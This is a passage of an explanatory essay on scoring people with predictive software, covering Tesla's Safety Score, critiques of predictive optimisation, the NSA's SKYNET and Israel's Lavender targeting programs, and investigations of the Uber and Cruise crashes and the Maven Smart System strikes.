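Tesla has used its Safety Score to set insurance premiums and to control who could test Full Self-Driving, its driver-assistance software. When the score launched in 2021, drivers who kept a good score for a week could ask to join the test, according to Business Insider's *Tesla's new software update can grade your driving skills*. One owner wrote in CleanTechnica's *I'd Bet Tesla's "Safety Score" Has Increased Safe Driving Significantly* (2021) that he was "obsessing" over his braking, his turns and when to switch on Autopilot, and was impatient to move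 from 99 to 100. He thought the score had made people drive more safely. He may be right, but drivers can also raise their scores without becoming safer. For example, a driver could go through a yellow light to avoid a hard-braking penalty. Version 2.2 of the score ignored hard braking at yellow lights, at least when the car's cameras recognised the light.

Version 3.0 made the number on the app's main screen much easier to raise, because it counts every mile driven with Full Self-Driving as a perfect 100. A driver who scores 80 at the wheel can get 90 by letting the software drive half of the miles, or 98 by letting it drive 90% of them, without driving any better. The formula also ignores hard braking in the five seconds after the software disengages, even if the driver braked because the software had made a mistake. Tesla may have evidence that miles driven with the software are safer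 on average, but the formula gives them 100 without measuring whether they are safer for a particular driver.

Tesla says it derived the formula from over 26.5 billion miles of driving, but its explanation gives no figures for how well the score predicts collisions among drivers whose records were not used to derive it. Drivers can't check this from their own experience, because collisions are too rare. By the formula, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would have a collision about once in 254 years with a score of 100, and about once in 123 years with a score of 80. An auditor with records from 50,000 drivers at each score could check it in one year, since the formula predicts about 197 collisions among those who score 100 and 406 among those who score 80. The audit should use drivers who have known their scores for some time, because hard braking may be a weaker sign of danger once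 people deliberately avoid it.

### The case against predictive optimisation

Tesla could correct a formula that failed this test, as the health program's manufacturer corrected its label. In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan argue that redesign will not rescue many systems of this kind. They use *predictive optimisation* for the practice of predicting a person's future with machine learning and making a decision about the person on that basis. The health program fits this definition, as does a premium based on predicted collisions. A fraud score mostly concerns what a driver has already done, so it falls outside, although several of the objections still apply. They list seven flaws:

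- *Prediction and intervention*: an accurate prediction may not reveal what would help. A defendant who is likely to miss a court date may need a reminder, not a cell.
- *The wrong target*: the label may not match what matters, as with health costs.
- *Changed circumstances*: the people in the training data may differ from those whom the system later scores.
- *Limits to prediction*: much of what happens to people is unpredictable, however much data a model has.
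- *Unequal performance*: a system may work worse for some groups, for reasons that no adjustment to the model can remove.
- *Contestability*: people often cannot challenge the decision effectively, and a proper appeals process would use up much of the money the system was meant to save.
- *Goodhart's law*: people change their behaviour to suit the score.

Wang's team argue that these flaws undermine developers' promises of accuracy, fairness and efficiency, even by the developers' own standards. They conclude that developers should have to prove that a system does no harm, instead of leaving critics to prove that it does.

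The health audit is good evidence that these flaws are not always hard to fix, since a new label removed most of the measured bias. But the fix required a cooperative manufacturer and researchers with access to the hospital's records, and it addressed only one of the listed flaws. An extra nurse may still help a less sick patient more than a sicker one.

A harder objection for Wang's team is that human judgement has most of the same flaws as predictive systems. A judge can't foresee a defendant's future either, may judge some groups less accurately, and may jail someone who only needed a reminder of their court date. The bail study suggests that judges make many errors that a model could avoid. The flaws in predictive systems therefore don't show that a city would do better without them.

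The critics can fairly answer that a single piece of software repeats its mistakes in every hospital that buys it, whereas different doctors make different mistakes. They can also point out that hospitals have other options besides software and human judgement. A hospital could hire more nurses, or admit everyone with three chronic conditions to the care program, without predicting anything.

The stakes also vary too much for a verdict on the whole category. A patient whom the health program ranks too low misses some extra help, while a defendant whom a bail model ranks too high may go to jail. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) takes a more case-by-case approach, offering questions for deciding whether a particular prediction task is legitimate and how to go about it. Wang and colleagues argue convincingly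 for demanding evidence before an institution adopts such a system, but less convincingly for expecting every system to fail.

### Whether people decided better

An audit can show that a score is flawed without showing that the people it replaced made better decisions. Obermeyer and colleagues could make a partial comparison because doctors had a say in who joined the care programme. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, which was not significantly different in the paper's test. Choosing those with the worst predicted health at each score level would have made it 26.9%.

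The doctors' choices look no better than random when judged by illness. The patients who enrolled had 3.3% of all the active chronic conditions in the hospital's data, while a random choice among patients with similar scores would have covered 3.4%. Choosing patients with the model trained on illness would have covered 6.4%, with the same number of patients from each score level.

This does not prove that the doctors chose badly. Some patients were ineligible because they lived in nursing homes or had gaps in their insurance, and a doctor may have known that a very sick patient would refuse the help or already had enough of it. The doctors also chose after the software had screened their patients, and nobody recorded whom they would have chosen from the full list without scores. A hospital could test this by randomly assigning some doctors to choose before they saw the scores, then comparing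 how their patients and the other doctors' patients fared.

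## Leaked documents and testimony on scoring people as military targets

Armies and intelligence agencies almost never let researchers compare their scores with records of the people scored, so what outsiders know about programs that rate people as military targets comes mostly from leaked slides and from officers who spoke to journalists anonymously. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, scored phones in Pakistan for how closely their users resembled al-Qaeda couriers. Israeli intelligence officers said the army rated almost every resident of Gaza for how likely they were to be a militant.

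### Signature strikes

In a *signature strike*, a drone crew attacks unidentified people because their behaviour fits a pattern that intelligence officers associate with fighters. For example, several armed men might load a truck at night and drive to a compound that militants have used before. They could be fighters, or villagers guarding goods in a region where many men carry guns. Their behaviour is used as a proxy for combatant status, and the explosion may destroy any evidence of who they were.

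Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* cites records in which US officials classified the vast majority of people killed in drone strikes as "unknown". An agency that doesn't know whom it killed can't calculate how often its patterns were right. The article also warns that relying on phone data could change the legal test. A civilian who belongs to no armed group becomes a lawful target by taking a direct part in hostilities. That depends on what the person does, while phone data mostly show whom they call and where they go.

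These data, called *metadata*, are the times, numbers and locations of calls, without the words. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata" (The Intercept, 2015). His remark could cover anything from tracking a known commander's phone to bombing a stranger because of his calling habits.

### SKYNET

The Intercept published the NSA's *SKYNET* (2015), a June 2012 presentation that former NSA contractor Edward Snowden had leaked. It describes an experiment by analysts who had the phone identifiers of seven couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leadership and looked for other people who used phones in similar ways. They searched among about 55 million phones that had appeared in Pakistan and had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan.

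The program calculated 80 features for each phone, covering calls, contacts and travel. A second NSA presentation, also called *SKYNET*, lists examples such as receiving calls but never making them, swapping SIM cards or handsets, and often switching the phone off.

The analysts first averaged the couriers' features and looked for phones close to the average, which worked badly. They then used a *random forest*, which builds many sets of yes-or-no questions about the features and combines their answers. They trained it on six couriers and a sample of ordinary phones, tested whether it could identify the seventh, and repeated this with each courier left out in turn. For the tests, they assumed that none of 100,000 randomly chosen phones belonged to a courier.

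The table gives the main results from the NSA's slides. The third column gives the false positive rate when the program misses half the couriers. The last column gives the number of phones the agency had already selected for surveillance.

| Examples used in training | Method | Ordinary phones wrongly flagged | Phones already under surveillance in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random choice | 50% | 0.64 (expected) |
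| Known couriers | Distance from the average | 20% | Not given |
| Known couriers | Random forest | 0.18% | 5 |
| Known couriers and phones from intelligence reports | Random forest | 0.008% | 21 |

A false positive rate of 0.008% in a test on 100,000 phones is based on only eight phones. The detection rate is even less certain, because half of seven couriers is three or four people. If the program found four of the seven, it could plausibly find anywhere from about 18% to 90% of similar couriers in general.

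Analysts chose the additional training examples by searching intelligence reports for the word "courier" and keeping the mobile phones with "interesting" travel patterns. This was also a problem, because the model learned partly from travel that analysts already found suspicious. That may help explain why more phones under surveillance rose to the top of its ranking.

The analysts took the 21 phones under surveillance as a sign that they were "on the right track". They had some reason to, since a random selection would have included fewer than one. But surveillance shows only that somebody at the agency had suspected the user, and the other 479 of the top 500 phones were not under surveillance. According to The Intercept, the visible part of the list included members of Pakistan's intelligence service.

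### The journalist at the top of the list

The analysts illustrated the method with the highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore. It probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The slide labels him a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood, and an employee of Al Jazeera. Zaidan "absolutely" denied belonging to either group.

His job is an obvious explanation for the score. He had interviewed Osama bin Laden several times, and in 2002 a man with a half-covered face handed him a cassette recording of bin Laden. A reporter who meets al-Qaeda's messengers is likely to travel and use a phone somewhat as they do. The program may therefore have accurately measured how closely he resembled them, but that resemblance was poor evidence that he belonged to al-Qaeda.

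Zaidan already had a number in a US database of suspected terrorists. The slides contain no evidence for that suspicion, but the analysts may have counted his high score as a success because it agreed with it. If the suspicion was based on the same contacts and journeys as the score, their agreement was little evidence that either was right.

Patrick Ball, director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, criticised the experiment in an interview with Ars Technica, which Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* summarises. He said there were too few known terrorists to train and test a model, and that the test was worthless if the NSA had used the same records for both. According to the slides, the analysts held out each courier before scoring him, so Ball's second criticism doesn't appear to apply.

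Ball's first criticism holds up better. If the seven couriers worked for one network, finding the seventh shows that the model recognised that network's habits, and a courier from another network might behave differently. Ball was milder when he spoke to SC Magazine, calling random forests a good algorithm but saying the training data was insufficient and unrepresentative.

### From error rates to precision

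As with the software that flagged drivers for fraud, a low false positive rate does not guarantee high precision. Precision also depends on the *base rate*, the share of the population that has the quality in question. Let b be the base rate, t the share of people with the quality whom the program catches, and f the false positive rate. Then:

Precision = (b × t) ÷ (b × t + (1 − b) × f)

The top of the fraction is the share of the population that the program flags correctly, and the bottom is the total share that it flags. For SKYNET, t was 50% and f was 0.18% or 0.008%. The slides give no estimate of how many couriers there were, so the table uses three possible numbers among 55 million phones, assuming one phone per courier.

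| Couriers in the population | Correctly flagged | Precision with 99,000 wrongly flagged (0.18%) | Precision with 4,400 wrongly flagged (0.008%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 0.05% | 1.1% |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 1.0% | 18.5% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 4.8% | 53% |

Even the better model would be wrong about most of the people it flagged unless there were thousands of couriers. Such a list would be a terrible way to choose whom to kill, though it could still help an analyst decide which phones to look at next by narrowing 55 million down to a few thousand.

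Nothing in the slides shows that the NSA used it that way. Popular Science reports that US drones have killed 3,994 people in Pakistan since 2004, fewer than the false positives alone at either error rate. The US therefore can't have attacked everyone the program would have flagged. Couriers are also more useful alive if they lead to someone important, and the CIA found bin Laden's hiding place by tracking one.

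Just Security considers it unlikely that SKYNET selected targets alone, and more likely that people selected them using metadata analysis as one of several sources. Those people could still make a subtler error, because an officer who already believes a man is a courier may read an ambiguous drone video as confirmation. Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) also found the program's purpose unclear, and the NSA did not immediately comment.

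SPYSCAPE's *SKYNET* reports that, after the government invoked state secrets, a judge dismissed a case brought by Bilal Abdul Kareem, a New Yorker whose lawyer says the US was trying to kill him. The court might otherwise have learned more about how the US chooses targets.

### Lavender

The evidence from Gaza connects scores to strikes much more directly, but it is largely testimony. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, and its Hebrew-language sister outlet, Local Call. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war and were directly involved in using AI to find targets.

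They say a program called Lavender analysed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It gave almost everyone a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. Another program, the Gospel, recommended buildings to attack.

Lavender learned from data on known members, but the officers did not describe its inputs in detail. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, the intelligence unit that developed Lavender, gives examples of useful features for such a system, including being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. These habits might single out a militant in peacetime, but families fleeing bombing also move and replace lost phones.

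The label may have been faulty as well. A source who worked with the data scientists said the training data included civil defence workers and employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not regard as militants. A model trained on those records could predict its label well and still mark rescue workers as militants. The officers said Lavender sometimes marked police, civil defence staff, militants' relatives, and people who shared a militant's name and nickname.

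The army turned to Lavender after widening the group of people it would bomb in their homes. In earlier wars, this group had included only senior commanders, and the army had first checked each man's rank, address and movements at length. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, which killed about 1,200 people in Israel, it decided to include every member of Hamas's military wing. It had not routinely tracked junior members and lacked the staff to investigate tens of thousands of them.

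About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected. They concluded that 90% were affiliated with Hamas, and the army then approved sweeping use of the lists. Four of the six officers said Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people at one stage.

### What "10% error" means

An error rate of 10% could mean that one in ten of the 37,000 people Lavender marked was not a militant, or about 3,700 people. It could also be a false positive rate, meaning that Lavender wrongly marked one in ten of the residents who were not militants. Applied to the whole population of 2.3 million, that would be about 230,000 people.

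The reporting supports the lower figure, because the staff drew their sample from people Lavender had already selected. The higher figure is also impossible if the totals are right, since a program that marked 37,000 people can't have wrongly marked 230,000. The 90% is therefore an estimate of precision and doesn't measure how many militants Lavender missed.

If Lavender wrongly flagged 3,700 of the roughly 2.27 million people who were not militants, its false positive rate would be about 0.16%. SKYNET's first random forest had almost the same rate, 0.18%, but its precision would have been only 0.05% if there were 100 couriers. Most of the difference in precision is because militants were far more common in Gaza than couriers were in Pakistan.

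The estimated size of Hamas's military wing also casts some doubt on the 90% figure. The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) gives a pre-war estimate of 25,000 to 30,000 members. If Lavender was right about 90% of the 37,000 people it marked, it had correctly identified 33,300, more than the estimated total. If it had found 30,000 members and wrongly marked the other 7,000 people, its precision would have been 81%. Members of Islamic Jihad, whom the estimate leaves out, could make up the difference, or the estimate may have been too low.

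The checkers may also have used a looser standard. They tested for affiliation with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's government, and one officer called the boundary of membership vague. He asked whether a man who helps Hamas without a salary, or one who has left, should count as a member. The checkers could also have repeated the software's mistakes if they relied on the same phone records.

### How a threshold turns a likelihood into a status

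Under the laws of war, a person either is a lawful target or isn't, and a rating of 79 out of 100 doesn't establish which. Nobody has shown that such a rating meant a 79% chance of being a militant. The army needed a threshold to turn the ratings into a list of targets, and the officers say the threshold changed. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that superiors shouted at the staff to bring more.

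An invented example shows why the threshold matters for the 90% figure:

| Threshold | People marked | Militants among them | Precision | Precision among those added by the last change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10,000 | 9,500 | 95% | – |
| 80 | 20,000 | 18,000 | 90% | 85% |
| 70 | 37,000 | 28,000 | 76% | 59% |

An army that tested its list at a threshold of 80 would find that 90% of the people on it were militants. If it later lowered the threshold to 70, a man rated 74 would become a target without having done anything new. The people added last would be much less likely to be militants than the average person on the list, and if the army kept quoting the old 90% figure, it would underestimate its errors by more than half.

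B. said that when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the machine began to flag civil defence staff and police officers who did not really endanger soldiers. If his account is accurate, the number of strikes the army wanted to carry out that day partly determined whom it treated as a fighter.

The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, but the law doesn't set a percentage for doubt. Just Security reports that the US Defense Department's manual rejected the presumption of civilian status at the time of the SKYNET reports, and that the International Committee of the Red Cross called for a careful assessment of the particular situation. According to the article, there is no reason in principle to treat a program's output differently from an informant's report, which can also be wrong. That seems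 right when the output is one piece of evidence among several. But an officer can ask an informant how he knows what he claims about a man, while Lavender's users say they did not have to examine the reasons for a rating.

### Twenty seconds, and what came after

B. said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, did dozens a day and added nothing except "a stamp of approval". The officers said that the only identity check required for a junior suspect was to confirm that he was male, which they could do by listening to his voice. A woman on the list was probably a mistake, because the armed groups have no women in their military wings.

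This check is logical, but it catches few of the mistakes that B. considered most common. In those cases, a militant had given his phone to his son, his older brother or another man, who would pass the check.

Reviewing 37,000 people at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. If each review took an hour, 100 analysts working eight hours a day would need about 46 days, which is slow but not absurdly so. One officer defended the 20-second review, saying that a junior militant was not worth the manpower and time.

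B. also defended the machine, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Meehl's evidence partly supports him, since formulas often predict better than even calm people. But a fair test would have compared Lavender's lists with those of analysts who had time to investigate, and the officers describe no such comparison.

Even when the software identified a militant correctly, a strike could kill the wrong people. Other software, including a program called "Where's Daddy?", tracked the marked men and alerted an officer when one entered his family's home. *Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), an edited Spanish version of the investigation, describes strikes that came hours later. In one, officers believed the target was at home at eight in the evening, and the air force bombed the house at three in the morning. He had moved with his family, and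 two other families were in the building. If 90% of marked men were militants and 80% of them were still at home when the bomb fell, only 72% of strikes would hit a militant.

A formula also produced the estimate of civilian deaths, which officers compared with a preset limit. The software took the number of people who had lived in a house before the war and reduced it by the share of residents thought to have left the neighbourhood. If half had left, a house that normally held ten people counted as holding five. But members of a household usually leave together, so the house might be empty. It might also be sheltering three families from elsewhere. A source said that the army once bombed a house without knowing that several families were hiding inside.

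In earlier wars, intelligence staff listened to relatives' phone calls after a strike to learn whether the target had died and how many civilians had died with him. The officers say the army dropped this step for junior suspects to save time. The army then lost its best chance of finding errors in the ratings, locations or estimates.

### The military's denial

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected this account in a statement to the Guardian. It said it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist. It described the "system" in the newspaper's questions as "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources" and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". It said information systems are merely tools for analysts, who must independently verify that each target meets the definitions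 in international law and complies with further restrictions in IDF directives. The IDF also said that members of organised armed groups and people who directly participate in hostilities are lawful targets, and that Israel's policy on this had not changed during the war.

On civilian deaths, the IDF said that its procedures require it to assess the expected military advantage and civilian harm for each target individually, not by category. It said that it does not attack when the expected harm is excessive, which commanders judge from the information available before the strike and not from the results. It also said that it reviews targets before strikes and chooses weapons to suit the target and its surroundings. It said that unguided bombs are standard in developed militaries and that its aircraft calculate a release point to drop them precisely, but that the clear majority of the munitions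 it used were precision-guided.

In the statement, the IDF accused Hamas of placing fighters and military assets among civilians, including in homes, hospitals, mosques, schools and UN facilities, and of using civilians as human shields. The IDF said it strikes only military targets and operatives, follows the rules on proportionality and precautions, makes efforts to reduce harm to civilians, and investigates exceptional incidents. It said it "outright rejects" the claim of any policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes.

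Part of this denial is hard to reconcile with a lecture that the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre gave at Tel Aviv University in 2023. He described a machine that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and said the military first used it in May 2021. "We rank the results and determine the threshold", he said, but he stressed that people make the final decisions. He may have meant a program other than Lavender, but a tool that ranks people this way does try to predict who is a militant.

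The two sides agree on more than the denial suggests. UPI (2024) reports that a military spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, defended the use of Lavender to collect and analyse information about alleged Hamas targets. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the military doesn't appear to deny using technology to produce targets on a large scale. They mainly dispute what analysts did after the software had marked someone. The military's account of its directives and the officers' account of what they did could both be accurate if staff ignored the directives, but the officers say the army itself had stopped requiring an independent check.

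### How far the testimony reaches

The officers' claims do not all have the same support:

| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Lavender played a central role in the war | All six officers |
| It marked up to 37,000 people at one stage | Four |
| Officers bombed a family's home while the target was elsewhere | Three, who said they had witnessed a case |
| The army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a junior suspect | Two |
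| An officer spent about 20 seconds on each target | B., about his own work |
| Officers lowered the threshold when targets ran short | B. |
| The training data included civil defence workers | One source who worked with the data scientists |

The officers had first-hand knowledge, and some described conduct that reflects badly on themselves, which people do not usually invent. One said he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. But readers can't check who the officers were or what they might have wanted from the interviews, and B. could be right that his own reviews took 20 seconds while other units took much longer. Kahn and colleagues, as noted earlier, doubt the reports of such short reviews.

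The Guardian received the same six officers' accounts from Abraham before he published them, and Fortune (2024) summarised his article, so neither report adds new witnesses. In September 2024, Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools the Israeli military was using in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations, and that using them risks violating the laws of war. This supports the concern about data quality, but it doesn't show how long an officer looked at each name.

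Abraham's claim that thousands of people died "because of the AI program's decisions" also goes further than the testimony. The officers said commanders decided to pursue junior members, bomb them at home, use unguided bombs and accept many civilian deaths. Lavender supplied names fast enough for the army to carry out those decisions. Without it, the army would probably have had far fewer junior targets, though it might also have chosen worse ones. The Spanish version adds that the army later stopped marking junior suspects in bulk for attacks on their homes, partly because of American pressure, so people could also limit how the system was used.

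*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence research institute RUSI, argues that the evidence suggests the military put speed ahead of accuracy, but that nobody can fully judge the reports unless the military gives access to its systems. With that access, some of the disputed facts would be easy to check. If the software recorded when an officer opened and approved each name, an investigator could calculate the typical review time in an afternoon. Checking the 90% figure would take longer, because the investigator would have to draw a new sample of marked people, many of them dead, and find out who they were.

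## Investigations of deadly errors by self-driving cars and AI-assisted strikes

US crash investigators often have a record of what the software registered and when, which outsiders lack for strikes in Gaza. The US military publishes much less about its strikes, so accounts of its errors depend heavily on anonymous officials. In the cases below, people or software treated something easy to measure, such as which side of a car an impact came from, as settling a more important question. Whether AI made the outcome worse is a separate question, and the answer is clearer for the cars than for most of the strikes.

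### Tempe, 2018

Just before 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental self-driving system hit her at about 39 mph and killed her. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) shows that the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 110 metres away.

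The software first classed each object it detected as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and a goal typical of its class, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle in a traffic lane. An object classed as "other" got no goal, so the software treated it as standing still. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk got no goal either. The software could still predict a crossing from their movement if it kept classing them as pedestrians, but it never classed Herzberg as a pedestrian.

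Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded the earlier positions and started again. This happened repeatedly in the last few seconds:

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the next lane |
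| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

At a walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, a person covers about 5 metres between the 5.2-second and 1.5-second entries, more than the width of a lane. Two positions a second apart would have shown that she was moving towards the car's lane, but the software could not work out a direction from a single position. When it kept an object in the same class long enough to build a history, it predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in the next lane would continue along that lane.

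At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the situation met Uber's definition of an emergency because the car needed to brake harder or more abruptly than set limits. Uber's engineers had worried that the car would brake violently for hazards that did not exist, so they had programmed it to wait one second before braking in an emergency, while the software verified the hazard or the operator took over. The car did not alert the operator when this second began.

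By the time it ended, the braking the software allowed could not prevent a collision. In that situation the software was designed to sound an alert and slow the car gradually, even though harder braking would have reduced the force of the impact. Uber had also deactivated Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking without fully replacing them.

A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that the discarded positions mattered more than the one-second delay. When the delay began, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg. If it had started braking immediately, within the software's limits, it would still have hit her at more than 30 mph. At 2.6 seconds before impact, when the software first classed her as a bicycle, the car was about 50 metres away and could have stopped in about 42 metres, but the software would have needed to predict by then that she was crossing.

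The operator was the remaining safeguard. Uber's procedures required her to watch the road with her hands near the wheel and a foot above the brake. Video from inside the car shows her looking down for a long period towards where she had put her phone. She looked up about a second before the impact, began to steer 0.02 seconds before it and braked 0.7 seconds after.

The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the force of the impact. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. But it also described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of operators, Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and Herzberg's crossing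 of the road while impaired by drugs.

Uber relied on an operator in the driver's seat, but confirming that she was paying attention was much harder than confirming that the seat was occupied, even though the company had a camera pointed at her. The automation probably changed the outcome, since it failed to predict Herzberg's path and made it easier for the operator to look away. One crash isn't enough to tell whether Uber's test cars were more dangerous than ordinary ones, because drivers of ordinary cars also look at their phones.

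Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when reclassifying it, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when braking can only make a collision less severe. Fortune (2019) reports Uber's claim that the new version would have begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This is Uber's assessment of its own fix, but it is consistent with the evidence that the car had enough time and distance to brake.

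The NTSB does not assign legal blame, and federal law keeps its accident reports out of civil suits for damages. In 2019, a county prosecutor in Arizona found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. In 2020, another prosecutor charged the car's operator with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

### San Francisco, 2023

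On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran over her and stopped. It then set off again with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with severe injuries.

The car was following its programming when it set off. According to a recall document filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, a Cruise car would either stay where it was after a collision or pull over out of traffic, depending on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. Pulling over makes sense after a minor scrape, because a car standing in a traffic lane can cause another crash.

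Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* summarises the engineering firm Exponent's findings. The pedestrian had fallen out of view of the car's lidar, a sensor that detects objects with laser light. The software misclassified the frontal impact as a side collision, so it directed the car to pull over. It also had the car's location wrong and did not register that the car was already in the lane next to the kerb.

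The location of the impact was thus a proxy for whether the car could safely move. That may work well after most collisions between two vehicles, but it doesn't show whether somebody is lying under the car. A driver who had just seen a person fall in front of the bonnet would have had a strong reason to stay put and look.

The evidence that software changed the outcome is stronger here than in the Tempe crash. The human driver would have hit the pedestrian even without a driverless taxi in the next lane, and an ordinary car might also have run over her. But a programmed manoeuvre directly caused the dragging.

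The penalties concerned what Cruise told the authorities about the crash. According to Fortune (2024), the company initially told some regulators only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman. Cruise commissioned a review from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which interviewed 88 employees and contractors and examined over 200,000 documents. According to Cruise, the review did not establish that anyone had intended to mislead regulators in briefings the day after the crash. Staff had played, or tried to play, a 45-second video that showed the dragging, but had not mentioned the dragging aloud. They seem to have treated showing the video as disclosure without checking that the officials understood it.

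The best account of Cruise's penalties comes from Humanoid Liability, a website about legal claims over robots, though it is a less authoritative source. It lists a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report to federal regulators, a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA, and a settlement of $8 million to $12 million with the pedestrian. Cruise also dismissed many of its leaders and cut 24% of its workforce.

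### How the Maven Smart System fits into a strike

Project Maven is the Pentagon's programme for using AI in targeting. *Maven's dawn*, an article by the journalist Namir Shabibi for the monitoring group Airwars, published jointly with The Intercept, describes its two main parts (Shabibi, 2026). One is computer vision, which uses models trained on drone footage and other imagery to detect objects such as vehicles. The other is the Maven Smart System, which combines many streams of data in a single display. Google pulled out of the project in 2018 after protests about its involvement, and the data-analysis company Palantir took its place.

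The Smart System analyses data from satellites, drones, radars, other sensors and intelligence reports to identify potential targets, according to the commentary *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). It has more than 150 inputs, according to *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, a Bloomberg News investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times.

A proposed target passes through a series of steps that the military calls the *kill chain*. Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers and commanders have traditionally had a role before a crew launches the weapon. Maven is used after the first intelligence arrives and before the later reviews. Officers can use it to compare potential targets and coordinate attacks, but people still approve the strikes. If the intelligence contains an old mistake, the later reviewers will see it on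 the same screen as the correct entries and may have no reason to doubt it unless they consult another source.

In March 2026, the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", a status meant to secure its long-term funding. According to the commentary, which cites Reuters, Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran. "Supported" could mean that the software found a target nobody knew about, or that it displayed one that people had chosen years before. The figure shows how widely the military used Maven, but not how much it affected any particular strike.

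Maven's contribution is clearer in a strike that Shabibi describes, drawing on Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of their surveillance focused on the compound. Maven's computer vision detected a vehicle elsewhere that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it.

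The vehicle was carrying three men home from work at an olive press. Two died, and the third, Barakat, lost his right arm. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review.

If Manson's account is right, the software changed the outcome, because the commander would probably not have known about the vehicle without it. The software correctly detected a vehicle, but the detection gave no evidence that the people inside were fighters, so the commander had to judge that from other evidence.

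### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children.

The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound belonging to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's military. According to the Los Angeles Times, satellite images show new walls and entrances separating the school from the compound, apparently complete by 2017. A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026), citing the New York Times, dates the barrier and the school's own entrance to 2016.

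At least one American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded remarks about them in 2019, but in a computer system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database, which staff use to choose targets. Nearly seven years later, that database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. As in Tempe, the important information had been collected but was missing when the decision depended on it.

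Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told Bloomberg that the administration then demanded an overwhelming attack, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They said staff entered the Minab site into Maven with its old classification, along with other potential targets, and it was among those recommended for the first day. It is unclear how much of that recommendation came from the software and how much from the staff.

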